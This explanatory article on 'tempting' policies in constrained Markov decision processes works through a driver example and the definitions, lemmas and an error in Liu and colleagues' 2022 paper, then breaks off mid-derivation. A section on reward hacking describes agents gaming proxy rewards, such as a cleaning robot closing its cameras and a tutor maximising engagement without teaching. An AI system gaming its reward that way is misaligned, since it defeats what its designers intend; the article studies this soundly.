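# Tempting policies in constrained Markov decision processes

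## Constrained decision problems and the cost threshold

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a cost when it does something dangerous, and its designers limit that cost. The usual mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "tempting" for behaviour that earns more reward than the best behaviour within the limit. The paper used this idea to show that an attacker can make an agent unsafe by raising its reward.

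### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process without constraints describes a world that changes step by step. At each step, the world is in some state, and the agent picks an action and collects a reward. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

Rewards arrive over many steps, so comparing two policies requires boiling each stream of rewards down to one number. The standard way is to add them up with weights that shrink over time. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how fast they shrink, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from the start counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The reward return of a policy is the expected value of this sum:

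$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The expectation averages over everything random: the starting state, the way the world moves, and the policy's own coin flips.

An automated driver travels on an endless road. At every step, including the first, it meets either open road (O) or a crossing (X), each with probability 1/2, whatever it did before. Driving fast earns a reward of 3 and driving slowly earns 1. The discount factor is 0.9. If the driver keeps no memory, two numbers describe its policy completely: $a$, the probability that it goes fast on open road, and $b$, the probability that it goes fast at a crossing.

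On open road the driver's average reward is $3a + 1(1-a) = 1 + 2a$, and at a crossing it is $1 + 2b$ by the same sum. Each kind of place comes up half the time, so the average reward per step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+2a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+2b) = 1 + a + b.$$

This average is the same at every step because the driver's choices don't affect what it meets next. The discount weights $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so $V_r = 10(1+a+b)$.

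### Cost, the threshold and the constrained optimum

A CMDP adds a cost signal to an MDP. Like the reward, the cost depends on what happens at each step, and the cost return $V_c$ is defined like the reward return, as a discounted expected sum. Costs in practice tend to be crude. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has simulated robots that incur a cost for hitting obstacles, breaking a speed limit, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb or leaving a permitted region. Several of these costs are yes-or-no.

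The driver's cost is of that sort, with a cost of 1 for going fast at a crossing and 0 for everything else. A crossing comes up with probability 1/2 and the driver speeds through it with probability $b$, so the average cost per step is $b/2$. Multiplying by the same factor of 10 gives $V_c = 5b$.

The cost threshold $\kappa$ is the highest cost return that a policy may have and still count as safe. A policy with $V_c \le \kappa$ is feasible. The constrained optimum $\pi^*$ is a policy with the highest reward return among feasible policies. An infeasible policy may have a higher reward return than $\pi^*$.

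For the driver, set $\kappa = 1$. Speeding on open road raises the reward and adds no cost, so the best safe driver always does it ($a = 1$). At crossings the limit requires $5b \le 1$, so $b$ can be at most 0.2. Reward return grows with $b$, so the constrained optimum is $a = 1$, $b = 0.2$, and the driver speeds through one crossing in five. This gives $V_r = 10(1 + 1 + 0.2) = 22$ and $V_c = 1$.

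A driver with a memory can do no better than the best memoryless driver. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains that both returns depend only on how often, in discounted terms, each action occurs in each state. For any policy, we can calculate the share of discounted visits to each state in which the driver takes each action. A memoryless policy that uses those shares as its probabilities has the same discounted frequencies, and so the same two returns. For example, suppose the driver always goes fast on open road but speeds at crossings only in the first two steps. Its cost return is $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$ and its reward return is 21.9, the same as for a memoryless driver with $b = 0.19$.

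The coin flip at crossings is harder to remove. A Markov decision process without constraints always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but one with a constraint may not. If the driver had to do the same thing at every crossing, it would have to go slowly at all of them, and its reward return would fall from 22 to 20. The paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal memoryless policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. The driver has one constraint and needs one extra action, the occasional fast crossing.

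An engineer may struggle to explain why a car chose an action at random, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes that randomisation is hard to justify where people expect accountability. But ruling it out can reduce the achievable reward, and it also makes feasibility harder to check. With one constraint and randomisation allowed, a designer can find out whether any feasible policy exists by solving one ordinary MDP that optimises the constrained quantity. For policies that never randomise, checking feasibility is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast on large problems.

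The optimum also depends on where the driver starts. If the first step is certain to be a crossing, the cost return becomes $b + 0.9 \times 5b = 5.5b$, and the highest safe value of $b$ drops to about 0.18. If it is certain to be open road, that value rises to about 0.22. An ordinary decision process has a single policy that is best from every starting state, but a CMDP may not. The pair (22, 1) is therefore specific to this road, this threshold and this even chance of starting at a crossing.

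### Why cost stays apart from reward

An alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent does something dangerous, and then maximise what is left. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Many algorithms do this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the cost is over the limit.

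Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for preferring the constraint to a fixed penalty. First, a designer who knows how much danger is acceptable cannot work out before training which penalty will produce that amount. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a penalty may stop it from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training, which matters if it learns in the real world.

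The driver example shows the first problem. Speeding at a crossing gains 2 in reward, so the best policy speeds at every crossing if the fine is below 2, for a cost return of 5, and never speeds at one if the fine is above 2. At a fine of exactly 2, every value of $b$ earns the same net reward, so maximising net reward gives no reason to pick the constrained optimum, $b = 0.2$, over any other value, including those that break the limit.

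The computer scientist Rich Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that CMDPs count against a narrow reading of this hypothesis, because they do not in general have an equivalent ordinary decision process with the same states and actions.

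A more practical objection to CMDPs, which Ray and colleagues address, is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If they write it badly, the agent will be unsafe, and the constraint will only have moved the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions, and that a rule against hitting people should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They offer the second point as a conjecture. It seems reasonable, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because a CMDP limits only what the designers chose to count as cost. The agent can still cause harm that they forgot to include.

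### What a limit on the average allows

The threshold applies to the expected cost, so it limits the average over many episodes (an episode is one run of the agent from start to finish), and a single episode can go well over it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

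The best safe driver has the same problem to a lesser degree. At $b = 0.2$ it speeds through a crossing on a tenth of all steps. With probability 0.1 it does this on the first step, which brings the cost to the threshold of 1 immediately, and on an endless road another fast crossing is certain to follow. At least one drive in ten therefore exceeds the threshold, even though the policy is safe by definition. The discounted cost of a single drive has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.69.

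Researchers have proposed stricter limits. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several, including a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a limit on the total cost that must hold with probability 1, and a limit that applies separately at every step. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, constrain a high quantile of the cost because, they argue, violations can stay frequent under a limit on the mean. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit, using Cantelli's inequality. Under this inequality, a random quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds its mean by $\lambda$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$.

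Such guarantees reduce the reward return, as the driver example shows. Suppose the designer uses Cantelli's inequality to ensure that at most one drive in ten exceeds a cost of 1. Then $b$ has to fall from 0.2 to about 0.03, and the reward return drops from 22 to about 20.3. The inequality is conservative, so the true chance of a violation would be lower than one in ten. If the limit must hold with probability 1, a memoryless driver can never speed at a crossing, and its reward return is 20. A driver with a memory could still speed until it had used up its cost allowance.

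Liu and colleagues limit the mean cost, as does most of the field. Lim and Yoo (2026) also start from this limit in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, but they point out that it must be on the same scale as the sum it restricts. The theory generally discounts costs over an infinite horizon, while many practical tasks add up undiscounted costs over an episode of fixed length. Over 100 undiscounted steps, the best safe driver has an average total cost of 10, so a designer who carried over the limit of 1 would be requiring a tenth of that cost.

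### The reward-cost plane

Liu and colleagues picture a safe reinforcement learning problem as a flat map, with reward return on the horizontal axis and cost return on the vertical axis. Every policy has one place on it. The threshold is a horizontal line at height $\kappa$, and the feasible policies are those on or below the line. For the driver, some of the places are:

| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $V_r$ | $V_c$ | Feasible at $\kappa = 1$? |
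|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast on open road only | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Constrained optimum | 1 | 0.2 | 22 | 1 | Yes |
| Coin flip everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 | No |
| Fast at crossings only | 0 | 1 | 20 | 5 | No |
| Always fast | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 | No |

Three of these policies have a reward return of exactly 20, with cost returns of 0, 2.5 and 5. Reward return alone is therefore a poor indicator of how dangerous a policy is, and an unsafe policy can also have a low reward return.

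Since $10b = 2V_c$, the reward formula can be written as $V_r = 10(1+a) + 2V_c$. Moving $a$ from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10 to the reward return at any given cost return. Plotted as $(V_r, V_c)$, the returns of all the driver's possible policies fill a parallelogram with corners at (10, 0), (20, 0), (30, 5) and (20, 5). The right-hand edge lies on the line $V_r = 20 + 2V_c$, where the driver always goes fast on open road and each extra unit of cost return adds two units of reward return.

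A point on this map is an average, and individual episodes can vary widely around it. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) has a related plot in which each point is one recorded episode, so a single policy appears as a cloud of points. The best safe driver's cloud would be centred on the threshold line, with many drives above it. On the map of policies, that driver is at (22, 1), where the threshold line meets the right-hand edge of the parallelogram. The always-fast driver, a tempting policy, is further up the same edge.

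## What makes a policy tempting

The always-fast driver has a reward return of 30, and the best safe driver has 22. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if its reward return is strictly higher than that of the constrained optimum. Written as a set, the tempting policy class is

$$\Pi^T = \{\pi \in \Pi : V_r^{\pi} > V_r^{\pi^*}\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies under consideration. A tempting problem is a safe reinforcement learning problem in which this set has at least one member.

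Cost does not appear in the definition and matters only indirectly, because the cost limit determines which policy is $\pi^*$. Liu and colleagues introduce tempting policies as "rewarding but unsafe", but they have to prove that "unsafe" follows from the definition. If several policies tie for $\pi^*$, they all have the same reward return, so we can compare with any of them.

The name fits because a learning algorithm improves a policy through many small changes that raise its reward return. Once the policy has reached the constrained optimum, any change that raises the reward return further makes it tempting. The best safe driver already goes fast on every stretch of open road, so it can get more reward only by speeding through more crossings.

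Liu and colleagues remark that temptation occurs naturally in many CMDPs, but that they found no earlier formal definition of it. The underlying idea already existed in optimisation theory, where people often say that a constraint binds when removing it would improve the best achievable value. A tempting problem is one whose cost limit binds in this sense. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues added the step of treating the policies that exceed the limit as a separate class, which let them ask whether an attacker could push an agent into that class.

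### Why every tempting policy is unsafe

The paper's first lemma states that no policy is both tempting and feasible. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that some policy $\pi'$ is both.
2. Because $\pi'$ is tempting, $V_r^{\pi'} > V_r^{\pi^*}$.
3. Because $\pi'$ is feasible, and $\pi^*$ has the highest reward return of all feasible policies, $V_r^{\pi'} \le V_r^{\pi^*}$.
4. These two inequalities contradict each other, so a tempting policy cannot be feasible. Its cost return must be above $\kappa$.

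Liu and colleagues take a slightly longer route, in which $\pi'$ replaces $\pi^*$ as the optimum and then has to earn more than itself.

The argument also applies outside Markov decision processes. For example, any flat that is better than the best one you can afford must be over your budget. The argument depends on a few conditions, each of which can fail.

A feasible policy has to exist, or there is no $\pi^*$ to compare with. The always-slow driver has no cost, so the driver's problem has a feasible policy at every threshold. If passing through a crossing instead had a cost of at least 0.3 at any speed, every policy would have a cost return of at least 1.5. No policy would then be feasible at $\kappa = 1$, and "tempting" would be undefined. Liu and colleagues avoid this case by considering only solvable problems.

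Some feasible policy must also attain the best reward return, not just approach it. Neural-network policies often choose between actions through a softmax function, which gives every action a positive probability. A driver with such a policy cannot always go fast on open road, so at $\kappa = 1$ its reward return can get arbitrarily close to 22 but never reach it, and no constrained optimum exists. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on provably safe reinforcement learning, notes another case: if reward and cost have different discount factors, there may be no optimal memoryless policy. Designers often choose a higher discount factor for cost than for reward. Liu and colleagues use the same factor for both.

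Either way, the definition is easy to fix by replacing $V_r^{\pi^*}$ with the supremum of the feasible reward returns, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. For the softmax driver the supremum is 22, and the proof works as before.

The last condition is that $\pi^*$ and the tempting policies come from the same set $\Pi$. Suppose a designer's benchmark is the best safe driver that never randomises, which has a reward return of 20. A driver that always goes fast on open road and randomly speeds through one crossing in ten has a reward return of 21 and a cost return of 0.5. It can beat the benchmark and still be safe because the benchmark is optimal only among safe drivers that never randomise.

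A similar mistake is easy to make in experiments, where researchers don't know $\pi^*$ and use a trained agent in its place. If training stopped at that driver, with returns of (21, 0.5), a policy with returns of (21.8, 0.9) would earn more than the trained agent and still be safe. Earning more than a trained agent therefore doesn't prove a violation, whereas earning more than $\pi^*$ would.

The comparison also has to use the same starting conditions. A driver that always speeds on open road and speeds through 19% of crossings is safe if the first step is equally likely to be open road or a crossing. If the first step is certain to be a crossing, the driver is tempting, because its cost return is 1.045 and its reward return is 21.09, just above the constrained optimum's 21.

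### Unsafe policies that are not tempting

For the driver at $\kappa = 1$, a policy is tempting when $10(1+a+b) > 22$, which simplifies to $a + b > 1.2$. Since $a$ is at most 1, $b$ must be above 0.2. A policy breaks the threshold exactly when $b > 0.2$, so every tempting policy breaks it, which confirms the lemma for this road.

Not every unsafe policy is tempting. The driver that goes fast only at crossings has returns of (20, 5). Its cost return is five times the limit and equal to that of the always-fast driver, but it is not tempting because its reward return is below 22. The driver that flips a coin everywhere, with returns of (20, 2.5), is also unsafe but not tempting. Even a driver with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, whose reward return is exactly 22, is not tempting, because the definition requires a reward return strictly greater than 22.

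On the reward-cost plane, the tempting policies are those to the right of a vertical line through $\pi^*$. By the lemma, none of them lies on or below the threshold. Many policies can lie to the left of the line and above the threshold. If we drew $a$ and $b$ at random, each uniformly between 0 and 1, we would get an unsafe driver 80% of the time and a tempting one 32% of the time. Most unsafe drivers are therefore not tempting under this distribution, though another distribution would give different shares.

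The robot tasks in the 2022 paper have the same structure. In the "Run" task, a simulated robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target and incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a corridor. Breaking the speed limit gets it to the target sooner, and Liu and colleagues give this as the task's example of tempting behaviour. Leaving the corridor brings no reward of its own, so a robot that leaves it slowly is unsafe without gaining any extra reward.

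A tempting policy need not be very dangerous either. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.21$, the driver's returns are (22.1, 1.05), so the policy is tempting but its cost return is only 5% over the limit. The lemma guarantees that the cost return is above $\kappa$, but not by how much. Some problems allow a stronger bound. For example, the driver cannot earn more than 20 without speeding at crossings. The right-hand edge of the parallelogram gives $V_c \ge (V_r - 20)/2$, so a reward return of 26 requires a cost return of at least 3.

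### How the threshold decides whether a problem is tempting

Liu and colleagues point out that the same CMDP can be tempting or not, depending on $\kappa$. For the driver, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 5, the constrained optimum is $a = 1$, $b = \kappa/5$, and its reward return is $20 + 2\kappa$. The highest reward return of any policy, safe or not, is 30, so the problem is tempting exactly when $20 + 2\kappa < 30$, or $\kappa < 5$.

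| $\kappa$ | $b$ at the constrained optimum | Its $V_r$ | Most extra reward from breaking the limit | Tempting problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 22 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 24 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 30 | 0 | No |

Lowering $\kappa$ can add policies to the tempting class but never removes any, because the reward return of the constrained optimum falls or stays the same. A driver with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$ has returns of (21, 5). It is unsafe at both $\kappa = 1$ and $\kappa = 0$, but tempting only at $\kappa = 0$. Tightening the limit to make an agent safer may therefore increase the number of policies with a higher reward return than the best safe one.

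The driver's cut-off at 5 follows from a general rule. The cut-off is the lowest cost return among all the policies that maximise reward when there is no constraint. If $\kappa$ is at least that high, one of these reward-maximising policies is feasible, and no policy can earn more. If $\kappa$ is lower, every feasible policy earns less than the maximum, and all the reward-maximising policies are tempting.

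The word "lowest" matters when there are ties. Suppose that speeding at a crossing earned 1, the same as going slowly. The highest possible reward return would then be 20, and every driver with $a = 1$ would reach it, whatever it did at crossings. At $\kappa = 1$ this problem would have no tempting policies. Liu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can ignore the cost in such a problem, because the most rewarding policies will meet the limit anyway. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey that repeats the definition, draws the same conclusion. The conclusion holds if only one policy maximises reward. Here, though, an algorithm that ignored the cost could settle on speeding at every crossing, with a cost return of 5. The absence of tempting policies guarantees only that at least one of the reward-maximising policies is safe.

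Liu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to cases where only the finished policy has to be safe. The survey calls this safe deployment and contrasts it with safe exploration, where every policy the agent tries during training must respect the limit. If speeding at a crossing earned no reward, ordinary reinforcement learning would produce a driver that slows down at crossings, but the driver would have to speed through some of them during training to learn this. Training on a real road would therefore require the constraint even though the problem is not tempting.

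Researchers often choose $\kappa$ so that the limit has some effect. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) train an automated tutor and set each cost limit to a fraction of an unconstrained policy's cost. For the driver, a fraction of one fifth would give $\kappa = 1$. If the unconstrained policy maximises reward, and has the lowest cost of any policy that does, then any fraction below 1 produces a tempting problem. In practice, training may not find such a policy, so a tempting problem is likely but not certain.

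It is harder to tell from trained agents whether a problem is tempting. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands learn to play the piano, tests agents on the same piece under four limits on actuator power, from 4.32 to 144. Raising a limit can never lower the best feasible reward return, since every policy that was feasible stays feasible. Agents trained with the CPO algorithm earned less reward under the two stricter limits than under the two looser ones, as one would expect if the limits bind. With another algorithm, CUP, loosening the limit did not consistently help, and agents under the loosest limit had the lowest average score for pressing the right keys. This is probably mainly because training was imperfect, although that score is also not the reward itself. Each agent trained for only five million steps, with three random seeds per limit, and under the strictest limit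 both algorithms finished with average costs above the limit.

### An error in the 2022 paper

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues give a condition that is supposed to rule out tempting policies. They write that if $\kappa$ is greater than the largest cost the agent can incur in one step, then all policies satisfy the constraint.

The driver is a counterexample to this condition. Its largest one-step cost is 1, so the condition implies that no policy is tempting at $\kappa = 2$. But the always-fast driver is tempting there, because its returns are (30, 5), while the constrained optimum's are (24, 2). The condition fails because it compares a limit on the sum of costs with the cost of a single step. It would be correct if the limit applied to each step separately.

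The correct condition follows from adding up the worst case. Let $C_m$ be the largest one-step cost. Then for every policy,

$$V_c \le C_m(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{C_m}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\kappa \ge C_m/(1-\gamma)$, every policy is feasible and none is tempting. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the driver, the bound is 10, but the problem stops being tempting at $\kappa = 5$ because on average half the steps are on open road and incur no cost. For an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, the corresponding bound is $T C_m$.

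None of the paper's theorems depends on the erroneous remark, and Liu and colleagues use the correct bound in a proof elsewhere in the appendix. But the remark, taken literally, would rule out tempting policies in all of the paper's experiments. The cost limit is 5 in every task, while a robot can incur a cost of at most 2 per step in the Run tasks and 1 in the others. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, the correct bounds are 400 and 200, so a limit of 5 is far too low to rule out tempting policies.

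### Conservative policies

A policy can also miss the constrained optimum by being too cautious. Yao and colleagues call a policy conservative if both its reward return and its cost return are lower than those of $\pi^*$, and they use the conservative and tempting classes to sort recorded data. At $\kappa = 1$, the always-slow driver and the driver that goes fast only on open road are both conservative. A conservative policy is always feasible, because its cost return is lower than that of $\pi^*$, which already meets the limit.

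Many policies are neither tempting nor conservative. The driver that goes fast only at crossings earns less reward than $\pi^*$ at a higher cost. A driver with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ has returns of (17, 1), so it earns less reward than $\pi^*$ at the same cost.

The definition of a conservative policy can be ambiguous when several policies tie for the optimum, because it refers to the cost return of $\pi^*$. In the variant where speeding at a crossing earns nothing extra, every driver with $a = 1$ and $b$ up to 0.2 is a constrained optimum at $\kappa = 1$. A driver with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$ is conservative compared with the optimum at $b = 0.2$, but not compared with the one at $b = 0$. The definition of a tempting policy avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on reward.

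### Reward hacking

A tempting policy scores well on reward and badly on something else that people care about, so it sounds like a case of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for cases where an agent optimises an imperfect "proxy" reward and therefore does poorly on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a well-known example, in which designers want a clean room but reward a cleaning robot for not seeing any mess, so the robot closes its cameras.

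In a tempting problem, the reward may be exactly what the designers intended. The always-fast driver does arrive sooner. The designers knew that speeding at crossings was dangerous, so they included it in the cost signal and set a limit on how much of it they would accept.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. This definition uses two reward functions and no threshold, whereas the definition of temptation uses one reward function, a cost function and a threshold. Hackability is also much harder to avoid. Skalse and colleagues show that, when all randomising policies are allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. By contrast, a designer can always eliminate tempting policies by raising $\kappa$ far enough, though this may mean accepting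 a great deal of danger.

The two ideas overlap if the cost signal is missing. Suppose the driver's designers care about reward minus four times the cost, but train it on the reward alone. The always-fast driver has the highest reward return, but by the designers' measure it scores $30 - 4 \times 5 = 10$, while the driver that speeds only on open road scores 20. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy and ending up with less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. With the open-road driver as the base policy, always driving fast is reward hacking. If the designers subtracted the cost only once, the always-fast driver would score 25 and beat the base policy, so it would not be reward hacking, though it would still be tempting at $\kappa = 1$.

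Olukola and Rahimi use constraints to guard against reward hacking in an automated tutor. The tutor's reward is student engagement, which is easier to measure than learning but a poor substitute for it. In data from the e-learning platform Junyi Academy, 26.5% of interactions showed engagement with no corresponding gain in mastery, compared with 3.1% in a second dataset. Olukola and Rahimi therefore set limits on costs for too little progress, undemanding activities and engagement without learning. A policy that gets more engagement than the best policy within these limits must break at least one of them, so it is tempting, and it may well be an example of reward hacking too.

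If a tutor kept students busy without teaching them, in a way that none of these costs measured, it would stay within every limit. By the lemma, it could not be tempting, no matter how little the students learned.

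## Why the best safe policy usually sits at the cost limit

At $\kappa = 1$ the best safe driver has a cost return of exactly 1. Liu and colleagues state in their second lemma that the constrained optimum of a tempting problem always has a cost return equal to the limit, $V_c^{\pi^*} = \kappa$, provided the agent may choose at random between whole policies.

### The coin-toss proof

Suppose someone proposes the policy that drives fast only on open road, with returns of (20, 0), as the constrained optimum at $\kappa = 1$. The always-fast policy, with returns of (30, 5), earns more reward. Consider a mixture that selects one policy before each drive and follows it throughout, choosing the always-fast policy with probability 0.2 and the proposed policy otherwise. Its reward return is $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 30 = 22$ and its cost return is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. The mixture is safe and earns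 more reward than the proposed policy, so the proposed policy is not the constrained optimum.

The general proof has the same form:

1. Suppose that the constrained optimum $\pi^*$ has a cost return below $\kappa$.
2. Because the problem is tempting, some policy $\pi'$ has a higher reward return than $\pi^*$. By the first lemma, its cost return is above $\kappa$.
3. Since $\kappa$ lies between the two cost returns, the number
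$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c^{\pi^*}}{V_c^{\pi'} - V_c^{\pi^*}}$$
lies strictly between 0 and 1.
4. At the start of each episode, pick $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The cost return of this mixture is $\alpha V_c^{\pi'} + (1-\alpha)V_c^{\pi^*} = \kappa$, so it is feasible.
5. Its reward return is $\alpha V_r^{\pi'} + (1-\alpha)V_r^{\pi^*}$, which is higher than that of $\pi^*$. But $\pi^*$ was supposed to be the best feasible policy, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

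An agent that follows the mixture has to remember the result of the coin flip. Liu and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of policies by giving the agent an extra indicator, 0 or 1, which it draws at the start of the episode and never changes. The lemma is about the constrained optimum in this enlarged set.

The constraint limits only the expected cost, so two policies with the same returns can carry very different risks. The memoryless driver that speeds through one crossing in five and the coin-toss mixture both have returns (22, 1), but the mixture is reckless for the whole of one drive in five. The standard deviation of a single drive's discounted cost is about 2.06 for the mixture and 0.69 for the memoryless driver.

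### When ordinary policies are enough

Without any mixing, the lemma can fail. The driver has only four deterministic memoryless policies, with (reward, cost) returns of (10, 0), (20, 0), (20, 5) and (30, 5). If it has to use one of these at $\kappa = 1$, the best safe choice is (20, 0), which incurs no cost even though the always-fast policy is still tempting. A deterministic policy that can also depend on the time step can get much closer to the limit. For example, speeding at crossings only on steps 1, 2 and 23 gives a cost return of 0.999.

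Liu and colleagues remark that most environments don't need the coin, because the returns of the original policies usually form a connected set, so some policy has a cost return of exactly $\kappa$. This argument is too weak, because that policy may have a low reward return. Suppose a single parameter $x$ between 0 and 1 controls the driver, with $b = x$ and $a = |1 - 2x|$. As $x$ increases from 0 to 1, the returns move continuously from (20, 0) to (30, 5), so the set is connected. But the driver slows down on open road at intermediate values of $x$, and at $x = 0.2$, where the cost return is 1, the reward return is only 18. The best safe setting is $x = 0$, which is well below the cost limit, even though every setting above 2/3 is tempting.

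The proof requires the returns to form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Classical theory shows that they do if the agent may use any memoryless policy, including randomised ones. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) represent a policy by an occupation vector, which lists its discounted action frequencies and determines both of its returns. For finitely many states and actions, the occupation vectors of all policies form a convex polytope, and memoryless randomised policies reach every point of it, a result they credit to earlier work. So for any coin-toss mixture of policies, some memoryless policy has the same returns. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* shows that memoryless policies are also optimal with countably many states and actions.

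On the driver's road, the memoryless policy can use the coin's odds as its action probabilities because speed doesn't affect how many crossings the driver meets. In other problems, the two can differ. If driving fast led to twice as many crossings as driving cautiously, a 20% chance of picking the always-fast policy would mean that the driver went fast at a third of all crossings (0.4 out of 1.2), and the matching memoryless driver would need $b = 1/3$.

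Denardo and colleagues also show that, with one constraint, some optimal policy is a random choice between at most two deterministic memoryless policies, which differ in a single state. The driver's two policies differ only at crossings.

Randomness in the environment can sometimes replace randomness in the policy. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018) prove that a deterministic memoryless policy can be optimal if the starting state and every next state are drawn from distributions in which each individual state has probability zero. Suppose the driver also sees a temperature reading, drawn uniformly from a continuous range at each step. If it speeds through a crossing only when the reading is in the coldest fifth of the range, its policy is deterministic but still produces a fast crossing one time in five.

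Even when requiring a deterministic policy worsens the result, the loss may be small. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that people in fields such as medicine often prefer a deterministic policy that is slightly worse. In its tests on problems where the agent sees only part of the state, the loss was negligible in most instances but larger in grid-crossing problems.

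A neural network of fixed size raises a different difficulty because it cannot represent every policy, and the returns of the policies it can represent need not form a convex set. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that a flexible enough network can make the resulting loss arbitrarily small. If the network can come within $\epsilon$ of any policy's action probabilities in every state, its normalised visit frequencies can come within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of that policy's. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 for the driver but 200 at the discount factor of 0.995 that Liu and colleagues use, so a long horizon requires a much closer fit.

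### The best reward at each limit

$P(\kappa)$ is the highest reward return of any policy whose cost return is at most $\kappa$. For the driver, $P(\kappa)$ is $20 + 2\kappa$ up to $\kappa = 5$ and stays at 30 above that.

Paternain and colleagues prove that $P$ is concave, so each extra unit of allowance adds at most as much reward as the one before. The coin toss gives a short proof. Suppose a fair coin chooses between the best policies for two different limits. The mixture's cost return is at most the average of the two limits, and its reward return is the average of the two best rewards, so $P$ at the midpoint of the limits is at least that average. Coins with other odds give the same result for the other points between the limits.

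On the driver's road, speeding always gains the same amount per unit of cost. Suppose instead that speeding gained 4 at half of the crossings and 2 at the rest. The best driver would speed at the lower-gain crossings only if its allowance more than covered the higher-gain ones, so $P$ would rise by 4 per unit of cost up to $\kappa = 2.5$ and by 2 per unit from there to $\kappa = 5$.

Concavity also explains the lemma. $P$ never falls as the limit rises, and because it is concave, it can't rise again once it goes flat. If the constrained optimum had a cost below $\kappa$, $P$ would be flat just below $\kappa$ and so at every higher limit too. No policy could then get more reward than the optimum, so the problem would not be tempting. For the four deterministic drivers, $P$ stays at 20 until $\kappa = 5$ and then jumps to 30. Because this $P$ isn't concave, the best safe driver can have a cost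 below the limit even when a tempting policy exists.

### The multiplier as a price

The slope of $P$ is the price of safety in units of reward. To calculate it for the driver, replace the limit with a charge: the driver pays $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above $\kappa$ and receives $\lambda$ for each unit below. This gives the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - \kappa).$$

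At $\kappa = 1$, it equals $10 + 10a + (10 - 5\lambda)b + \lambda$. The driver should always go fast on open road. At crossings it should speed every time if $\lambda$ is below 2 and never if $\lambda$ is above 2. The highest value that any policy can reach is therefore

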